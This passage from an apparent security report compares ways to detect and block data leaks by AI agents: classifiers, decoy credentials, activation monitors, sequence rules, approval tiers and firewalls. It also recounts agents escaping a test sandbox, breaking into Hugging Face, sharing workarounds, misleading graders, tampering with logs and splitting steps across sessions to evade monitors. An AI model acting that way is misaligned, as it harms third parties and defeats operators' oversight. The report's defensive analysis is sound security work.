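A trained classifier learns from examples instead of relying on written rules. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained several classifiers on sessions in which agents used tools through the Model Context Protocol. The main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks altered the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response, or both, for example by replacing a file path. Some attacks could lead to exfiltration, but the dataset also covers other kinds of harm.

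The study compared two kinds of information about each call:

- **Metadata:** the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number computed from its arguments that doesn't reveal what they mean.
- **Content:** the text of the arguments and the response, which another model converts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

Zavrak's main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A neural network that used only metadata scored 0.640, and the same type of network scored 0.917 with content.

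The choice of classifier mattered less than the content, although simpler methods did best:

| Classifier using content | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that includes links between calls | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

The last three classifiers ignore the order of the calls and receive only the average and maximum of each number over the whole session. Schonlau and colleagues similarly found in 2001 that a method that ignored order had the best trade-off at most of the false-alarm rates they were interested in. Sequence rules may still be useful for exfiltration, because the attacks in Zavrak's data changed what the calls contained and usually left their order alone. But these results are another reason to test a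 sequence rule against a simpler method.

The content also matters for attacks that alter very little. In one run, the network caught 86.9% of the attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only about 21 of the 57 that changed arguments alone. A leak can change only the arguments, for example when the agent sends an ordinary email to the wrong address. A rule with a list of approved recipients would handle that case better than a general measure of meaning.

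Researchers often test such classifiers by splitting sessions at random into training and test data. Zavrak found that this can put the same task in both sets, so the classifier may learn to recognise the task instead of the attack. When the two sets contained different tasks, the AUROC of a metadata classifier fell from 0.898 to 0.640. The scores in the table come from this stricter test.

All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless sessions came from eight. The study therefore also could not rule out that a classifier using content had partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak checked that metadata alone doesn't identify the model, but the content still might. A test using only that model's sessions would have settled the question, but too few of them were harmless.

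Results were worse on another dataset, which had shorter sessions and subtler attacks. The best classifier there, a random forest, scored 0.784, caught 61.3% of the attacks and flagged 21.1% of the harmless sessions. A classifier trained on public data may therefore perform worse on a company's own agents.

The classifier needs the full text of the tool calls, which, for privacy reasons, a company may not want to store or analyse. It also needs people to label sessions. For one of the neural networks, cutting the labels to a tenth lowered the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.800. Running the classifier should take fairly little compute, since most of the work is converting text to numbers, but Zavrak reports no running times. The classifier judges a session only after the last call, so in this form it can't block anything.

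### Fake credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken, is a fake password or access key that has no legitimate use. *PHANTOM* (2026), a study of how to make convincing decoys, explains that any contact with one is therefore strong evidence of a breach. Some decoys send an alert when somebody tries to log in with them, which can reveal a theft that the monitor on the agent's machine missed.

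The study's claim needs some qualification for AI agents. An agent that searches every file for a word will also open the decoy, and an agent with a login problem may try any key it finds. The operator would probably want to know about the failed login but not the search, so an alert when somebody uses a key from the decoy is better evidence of a problem than an alert when a program opens the decoy.

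Decoys also have to be believable. *PHANTOM* points out that fakes made from a general template lack the company-specific names and details found in real credentials, so a careful attacker can recognise them.

Operators can give agents fake tools as well as fake keys. Thinkst's *one for all the models out there* (2026) presents a server whose tools appear to hand out credentials for other services. The server sends an alert when an agent calls one. Thinkst, which sells decoys, advises companies to add the server to their agents' settings without switching it on, so that an alert means an agent or its operator tried to get the credentials.

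A decoy works only if the attacker touches it. In the inventory example, the agent copies one known file and uploads it, so it would never encounter a decoy credential. Decoys also don't protect the real secrets next to them. Their main advantage is that they should cause few false alarms, unlike most of the other methods.

### A prototype with decoys, a tally and model internals

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) combined decoys with two other methods of detecting stolen credentials. They call their system a research prototype and don't claim it is ready for use.

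They place the decoys in the text the model receives, while the software that runs the tools keeps its own record of which credentials are real. Suppose the text contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker picks one at random. If the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability *β*, the chance of catching the attacker is:

> *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

With one real credential, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of catching an attacker who picks one credential at random is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. The formula fails if anything in the text shows which credential belongs to a working tool, because the attacker will no longer choose at random.

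The prototype also takes readings inside the model before it writes anything. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The prototype averages the activations at the end of the prompt, in the last quarter of the layers, and measures how far they are from their usual values. For one layer, the distance is roughly:

> √( Σ (*z*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)² / *s*ᵢ² )

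Here *z*ᵢ is one of the numbers, and *μ*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ² are its mean and variance over 500 harmless prompts. A large distance means the model's internal state is unusual compared with its state on harmless prompts. A small neural network, trained on examples of harmless requests and attempts to get credentials, then uses the distances from all these layers to classify the request. This can detect a request for a credential even if the model would have encoded the credential in its answer, because the check runs before the model answers.

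The third component keeps a running total of leakage, to counter attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. After each message, a trained model gets the real secret and 16 alternatives and estimates which one fits the message. If it gives the real secret a probability of *p*, the message scores log₂(17*p*) bits. A message that reveals nothing leaves the real secret at 1/17 and scores 0. If the probability doubles to 2/17, the message scores 1 bit, and if the model is certain of the real secret, it scores about 4.09. The prototype adds up the scores and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10.

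One message can't use up this budget, so the tally would miss a secret sent all at once. The decoys and the activations are meant to catch that. Chauhan and Revankar also warn that the score is an estimate and can be lower than the true leakage.

They tested attacks in a single message on prompts from public benchmarks, and measured false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Components | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Added delay |
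|---|---|---|---|
| Check for leaked decoys | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Activations | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Everything except activations | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Everything | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The activations add a lot, but operators can read them only if they run the model on their own machines. Most companies that use a commercial model over the internet would get the 71% version at best. Chauhan and Revankar call their figures controlled laboratory results, and they haven't tested whether activation detectors trained on one model work on another.

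The researchers tested the tally on 50 conversations they made up, each with 20 messages and four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The tally detected 90% of the conversations, usually around the ninth message, when the attacker could already have obtained part of the secret. A language model that checked each message separately detected 12%. In the conversations the tally missed, the attempts came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. Starting a new conversation resets the tally unless the operator saves it.

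The tally caused no false blocks, but every conversation in the set contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often the tally would interrupt a long, harmless conversation. Fifty invented conversations are also too few to show that the tally works in general.

For an agent that runs commands, the biggest limitation is that the prototype doesn't check tool-call arguments. If the agent sends a key in a shell command, as in the payment example, the checks on its written answers won't find the key. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and recommend applying the same decoy and leakage checks to each tool call before it runs.

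### Snowflake's reviewer

A language model can interpret the user's request and the purpose of the work, which a fixed rule can't. Snowflake, which stores and processes data for other businesses, used language models to search its own agents' sessions for signs of computer misuse. The system removes sensitive details, divides long sessions into overlapping parts, and checks suspicious parts more closely in a separate stage. It then combines the findings for each session.

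Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that the system had flagged:

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real problems, only 8% of the flagged sessions would have been worth an alarm. Most of the others were legitimate tasks that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context. The confirmed cases included harmful actions that users had directed agents to take and actions that went beyond the agents' instructions. Some of these actions were blocked, while others took effect.

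Snowflake cautions that these results don't measure accuracy in production, because the reviewers saw only sessions the system had already flagged. The number of attacks it missed is therefore unknown. Snowflake also doesn't say how many sessions the system checked in total. If it checked a very large number, 610 flags might be few, and 3.4% precision could be good for such rare events.

Snowflake mentions an accuracy of 98.2% and a typical delay of less than a second in its plans for the next version. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If 10 of every 100,000 sessions contain an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

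### Choosing between them

The test figures can't be used to rank these methods, because each test used different sessions and different kinds of attack. Comparing what each method requires and when it can react is more useful.

| Method | What it needs | When it reacts | What it caught | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Control of the agent's machine, labels for sensitive files, approved servers for each task | Before a command's effects become permanent | All 344 attacks it could trace | Slow tracing and a long policy |
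| Zavrak's classifier | Full text of tool calls and labelled examples | After the session | 92.7% of attacks on the main dataset with XGBoost | Labelling and access to private text |
| Chauhan and Revankar's prototype | Decoys and, for the best results, the model's activations | Before or just after each answer | 94% of single-message attacks, 90% of 50 slow leaks | About 16 ms per message, plus training for each model |
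| Snowflake's reviewer | Full session records and people who can find out what was authorised | After the session, in this test | 21 confirmed cases, misses unknown | Reviewing about 29 flagged sessions for each confirmed one |

Tether is the closest to a sequence rule and improves on it most directly. If an agent mostly moves files around with ordinary commands, labels can prevent the same leaks as the two-state machine while allowing more harmless uploads. They help less if the agent has to read confidential text and then write to outsiders, because the context label soon blocks everything. In the takeover example, Tether could stop the revealing email to the supplier only by stopping every other outside email too. A language model might or might not detect that the email hints at the decision.

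A classifier makes more sense for a company that already has many labelled incidents, but few companies are likely to have enough from their own agents. Decoys are easy to add to any of the other methods because they don't require a complete log or a definition of what a leak looks like.

Operators can also combine detectors. Chauhan and Revankar's full prototype raises an alarm if any component does. This catches more attacks, but its false-positive rate can't be lower than that of its worst component. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. For example, if each catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent, together they catch 81% of attacks and flag 0.25% of harmless sessions. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual but harmless session can trigger both.

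Cai and colleagues suggest a version of this in which NeuroTaint first finds a possible data flow and a language model then assesses whether it is harmful. This gives the language model less text to process and evidence of where the data came from. But the model still needs information about what the user authorised, which separated most of the false alarms from the real cases in Snowflake's review.

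## Should such rules be allowed to stop an agent?

When a rule fires, the monitor can alert someone after the action, hold the action until a person approves it, or block it outright. Suppose an agent has read a file of access keys and then asks to upload something to a server outside the company. Each response has its own costs:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | If the monitor crashes |
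|---|---|---|---|
| Alert afterwards | A reviewer spends time on a harmless session | The keys leave, and nobody replaces them | The agent carries on, and the lack of alerts looks like good news |
| Hold for approval | The agent waits while the user answers a needless question | The keys leave without a question | The agent waits for an answer that can't come, or carries on unchecked |
| Block | The task takes longer or fails | The keys leave, and people who trust the block may not check | All uploads stop, or all go through |

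If a rule only sends an alert, the agent can still send out the keys even when the rule correctly detects the theft, because the first alarm often comes only at the harmful call. The operator may still have time to replace the keys before a thief uses them, but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential inventory once an outsider has read it.

The last column depends on whether the monitor is set to *fail open*, which lets the agent carry on without it, or *fail closed*, which stops the agent until someone repairs the monitor. A sequence rule also relies on what the monitor has recorded so far. If the two-state machine restarts in the middle of a session, it starts in Clear and has no record that the agent read the keys. It should either rebuild its state from the log or restart in Exposed.

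Neither setting helps if the monitor keeps running but no longer matches anything, as happened with Maiorano's web-shop rules. Regular test attacks can reveal this. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes combining such tests with gradual rollouts, so that a faulty update doesn't disable every monitor at once.

### What a wrong block costs

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends partly on how many harmless actions a rule stops for each leak it prevents. Let *p* be the rule's precision, *L* the average loss that a correct block prevents, and *c* the cost of a wrong block. Compared with letting the action through, blocking pays if:

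> *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *L*/*c* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per real alarm. The table again assumes 10 attacks per 100,000 sessions, and also assumes that a wrong block takes 10 minutes of a developer's time.

| Detector | False alarms per real one | Loss at which blocking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules on AgentDojo | about 4,200 | about 700 working hours |
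| ContrAgent's figures on AgentDojo | about 110 | about 19 working hours |
| CloneGuard's rate for a read followed by a web request, with an assumed recall of 70% | about 0.3 | about 3 minutes |

The losses from a leak of customer records could easily exceed the value of 700 working hours, so blocking could be worthwhile even with a poor detector. But it prevents losses only if developers leave it on. The general rules would interrupt nearly 3 in 10 harmless sessions, and developers would probably demand an exemption or switch the monitor off, as Target's staff did with automatic deletion.

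The high false-positive rate is also why Kekatos and colleagues would not use their general rules for gating. An operator could still block a narrow combination if measurements on the company's own sessions show that it almost never occurs in harmless work.

### Asking a person

Holding an action until the user approves it looks like a good compromise, because a wrong hold may waste seconds, whereas a wrong block wastes minutes. But it works only if the user reads the approval request. If users refused real attacks as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would stop about one in seven of those held. They might stop more if they were asked less often.

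In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026), NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, warns that developers who keep having to approve actions may start approving them without review. The team still recommends requiring a new approval for every action that would breach an agent's isolation, such as opening a network connection. It considers the common alternative, a single approval that covers all later uses, inadequate.

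Fresh approvals mean more questions, and more questions encourage the habit that the team warns about. Its answer is to settle most cases in advance, using four tiers:

1. Deny access to critical files outside the agent's workspace, with no way for a user to override this.
2. Allow reading and writing inside the workspace, except for configuration files.
3. Allow particular operations that a task needs, such as reading one named key.
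4. Deny everything else by default, but let the user approve individual cases.

Only the last tier produces questions. It produces fewer when the operator has anticipated the agent's work well, so the lists need a silent run, as a sequence rule does.

### The case for a fixed rule

Checking a fixed rule can be quick, although collecting the events it needs can be slow, as with Tether's tracing. The same events also give the same result each time, which may not be true with a language model. After a block, an operator can identify the rule and the events that matched it, then replay the session to test a corrected rule.

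Kekatos and colleagues argue that rules written as formulas are also easier to audit and reuse than checks that programmers write separately for each application. They present their approach as a supplement to rules about single calls.

Another advantage of fixed rules is that persuasive text doesn't affect them. An attacker who writes "the user has already approved this" may convince a language model that reviews actions, but won't change the result of a rule that checks an approval record. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to mislead the automated graders of a hacking test, in some cases by printing deceptive output. False evidence can still make a rule give the wrong result, as the planted payee lines showed.

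Fixed rules can also check malicious commands that a language model might refuse to process. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, it first sent the attacker's commands to commercial language models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to a model on its own machines. An operator who relies on an outside model to approve or block an agent's actions could have the same problem during an attack.

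### What can go wrong with blocking

A block can prompt an agent to look for another route, as it did with Codex. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to files on the internet that the agent couldn't access. The network restriction worked, but the agent kept trying and eventually attempted to break into an internal server to get a connection.

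OpenAI saw a similar pattern in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means.

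These findings are a reason to block more carefully. The monitor should explain each block to the agent and, where possible, offer a permitted way to finish the task or hand it back. It should also count refused attempts and pause the session after a few, since each new attempt gives the agent another chance to find a gap. Instructions to the agent may help too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than one percent of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. OpenAI reported this figure itself, from a test it created after an incident.

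A more ordinary objection is that the rules need upkeep. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends running automated tests of known attack paths whenever someone adds a tool or connector, because each addition changes the agent's exposure. The tests would include an agent trying to read its own credentials or contact a server that isn't on its list. They reduce the work of maintaining rules, but somebody still has to find the attack paths they don't cover.

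Rules that successfully block an agent can also make people too confident. Thakker suggests assuming that an attacker will eventually manipulate the agent, then measuring how far the agent gets, which controls hold and how long people take to notice. He warns against rehearsing only conspicuous incidents. In the costliest one he had seen that year, agents spent roughly $500,000 on cloud computing in about 36 hours, and people noticed because of the bill. He says a better exercise is to simulate a support agent that leaks a few customer records at a time over a week, inside replies it is supposed to send.

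That exercise is especially difficult for sequence rules, because the agent normally reads customer records and then answers customers, and the replies that leak data may be days apart.

### Controlling where the agent can connect

An operator can avoid many of these decisions by blocking the agent from reaching unfamiliar servers. NVIDIA's red team considers controls on *network egress* (outgoing connections) mandatory. Its other mandatory controls block the agent from writing files outside its workspace and from changing configuration files anywhere. The team wants the operating system to enforce the file restrictions so that they also cover programs the agent's commands start.

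A firewall with a list of approved servers makes the standard exfiltration rule largely redundant. The firewall blocks contact with any server not on the list, whatever the agent has read, so it doesn't need a record of earlier events or a complete list of sensitive files. It can still block harmless work when a task needs an unapproved server. But people can fix this by adding one address to the list, which is easier than working out why a combination of events matched the rule.

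Sequence rules can still add something when an agent contacts approved servers. Thakker points out that an ordinary request to an approved server can carry data in its web address, and that approving a site means trusting the platform but not everything people can write on it. He says most lists of approved servers fail at package installation, because companies end up adding the public package sites. For packages, he recommends an internal copy that the company controls.

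He doesn't think network controls can solve the problem of data leaking through web addresses. He would instead require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or does anything else with serious consequences. This is a sequence rule, although he presents it as a principle of system design. It covers every kind of planted instruction without having to recognise any of them. But coding agents read outside documentation constantly, so the rule would soon apply to most of their sessions.

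Many teams begin with a short list of forbidden commands. Thakker considers this a reasonable first step, but would move on to a list of permitted commands, because a coding agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". NVIDIA's red team says that blocking individual commands should be redundant if the operating system's restrictions work, though it may help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

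### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that egress control can fail and that an alarm may not stop an intrusion. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The agents got out of their test environment through an internal service they had permission to use, then broke into Hugging Face. Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions instead of solving the tasks.

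OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed parts of this at different times:

| Date in 2026 | What someone or something detected | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reported suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
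| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's systems linked several signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI reported unusual calls related to identities and access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |

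The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the failure to how people handled the evidence.

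An automatic stop on 27 June would have halted that run. But the agents were assigned to exploit software, so some suspicious network activity was part of the test. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so it is unclear how often such a rule would have stopped legitimate tests. A rule based on what an agent attacked, rather than how, would have suited this test better. It would let the agent attack its assigned target and stop the run if it attacked anything else.

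The response on 5 July shows the limits of closing one gap at a time. OpenAI repaired the server and blocked the known routes, but an agent reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. The agents still had the same impossible tasks and plenty of time to work on them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses language models to sort its security alarms, and says that a correlation between signals revealed the compromise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later report, adds that several security layers had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority enough, so the company was late to connect them. The agents had been inside the network for about two and a half days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure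 Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

In that time they stole credentials, accessed source code and gained administrative control of several groups of servers. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appear to be related to the tests, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze also reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets involved, because the agents had encoded their traffic. An operator who relied on that search would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

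Both companies have since sped up their alerts. Hugging Face says a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Under the new policy, a test should stop when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real, whereas in June the test kept running.

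An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, the agents obtained internal settings from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 and posted working credentials to their message board at 05:04. Investigators counted 7,677 actions that day, an average of about 160 every half hour. A pause can limit an intrusion at this speed, but only a control that acts before the call could have kept those credentials from spreading.

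OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says a language model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session the company tested. OpenAI made both claims after it knew what to look for. A flagged action may also still go ahead if the person who receives the alert allows it.

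Elastic's account of the attack has a similar limitation. The company matched its detection rules to the stages of the intrusion after the details were public, and it states that it didn't replay Hugging Face's records and doesn't claim complete coverage. The mapping shows which rules address similar behaviour, but not whether they would have fired in time, stood out among other alarms or stopped the agents.

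A sequence rule that checks one session at a time could also have missed commands split between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a study by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unsanctioned collaboration. One agent could find credentials and another could use them, so neither session would contain both steps. To catch this, the monitor would need to share its state between sessions, or treat everything on a shared server as sensitive once an exposed agent had written there.

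A blocking rule also depends on records and settings that the agent can't change. METR and Redwood found that agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its graders and monitors received. Axios reports that in separate activity inside OpenAI's systems, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

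### A coding agent with repository access

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair the login to a payment service. The agent works in a private repository, installs packages, reads public bug reports on a code-hosting site, and tests the login. Thakker wants branch protection to belong to version control, network limits to the firewall and access to credentials to the identity system, so that they hold even if the agent gets around its command policy. The table follows his advice and NVIDIA's, and adds places for sequence rules and decoys:

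| Action | Where to control it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting a server other than the package copy, the code host or the payment service | Firewall | Block |
| Using the payment key | A credential broker that adds the key to login requests | Allow, without giving the agent the key |
| Writing outside the repository or changing the agent's own settings | Operating system | Block, with no option to approve |
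| Pushing to a protected branch or merging code | Version control | Block |
| Adding a new package | Internal package store | Hold |
| Deploying software or deleting shared data | Deployment system | Hold |
| Sending a decoy key anywhere | Network proxy | Block and alert |
| Posting publicly on the code host after reading a confidential file | Sequence rule | Hold |
| Making a third attempt at something the monitor has refused | Counting rule | Pause the session and alert |
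| Running an unusual command that stays inside the sandbox | Command log | Record only |

In a hypothetical session, the agent edits the login function and tests it through the broker without triggering any rule. It then opens a confidential design document to check how logins should work, which changes the sequence rule's state to Exposed. Next it reads a public bug report in which an outsider has planted an instruction to send the document to an unfamiliar server. The agent tries to send it, and the firewall blocks the connection.

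The agent then tries to post the document as a comment on the bug report. The firewall allows this because the code host is an approved server. The sequence rule holds the comment and shows the developer its text, destination and the name of the confidential file. A simpler rule could hold every public comment, but it would also interrupt sessions in which the agent had read nothing confidential. If such interruptions are rare, the simpler rule is better because it doesn't depend on recognising every time the agent reads something confidential.

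The operator can adjust the rule's response over time. If developers refuse nearly every comment the rule holds, the rule can start blocking such comments outright. If developers approve nearly all of them, the operator should examine a sample before relaxing the rule, since developers may be approving out of habit. A rule that holds comments several times a day needs a narrower condition, whatever developers decide.

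If the sequence monitor crashes, the system should block public posts but let the agent keep editing and testing inside the sandbox. The developer temporarily can't publish comments but can keep working. Blocking everything would be safer only if the agent could leak data by some other route, which the firewall is supposed to prevent.

Pausing the session doesn't remove the planted instruction. Thakker warns that a manipulated agent may have copied an instruction into its memory, a shared configuration file or a template, where the next session will read it. Before restarting the agent, the operator has to check everything it could write to, including the repository.
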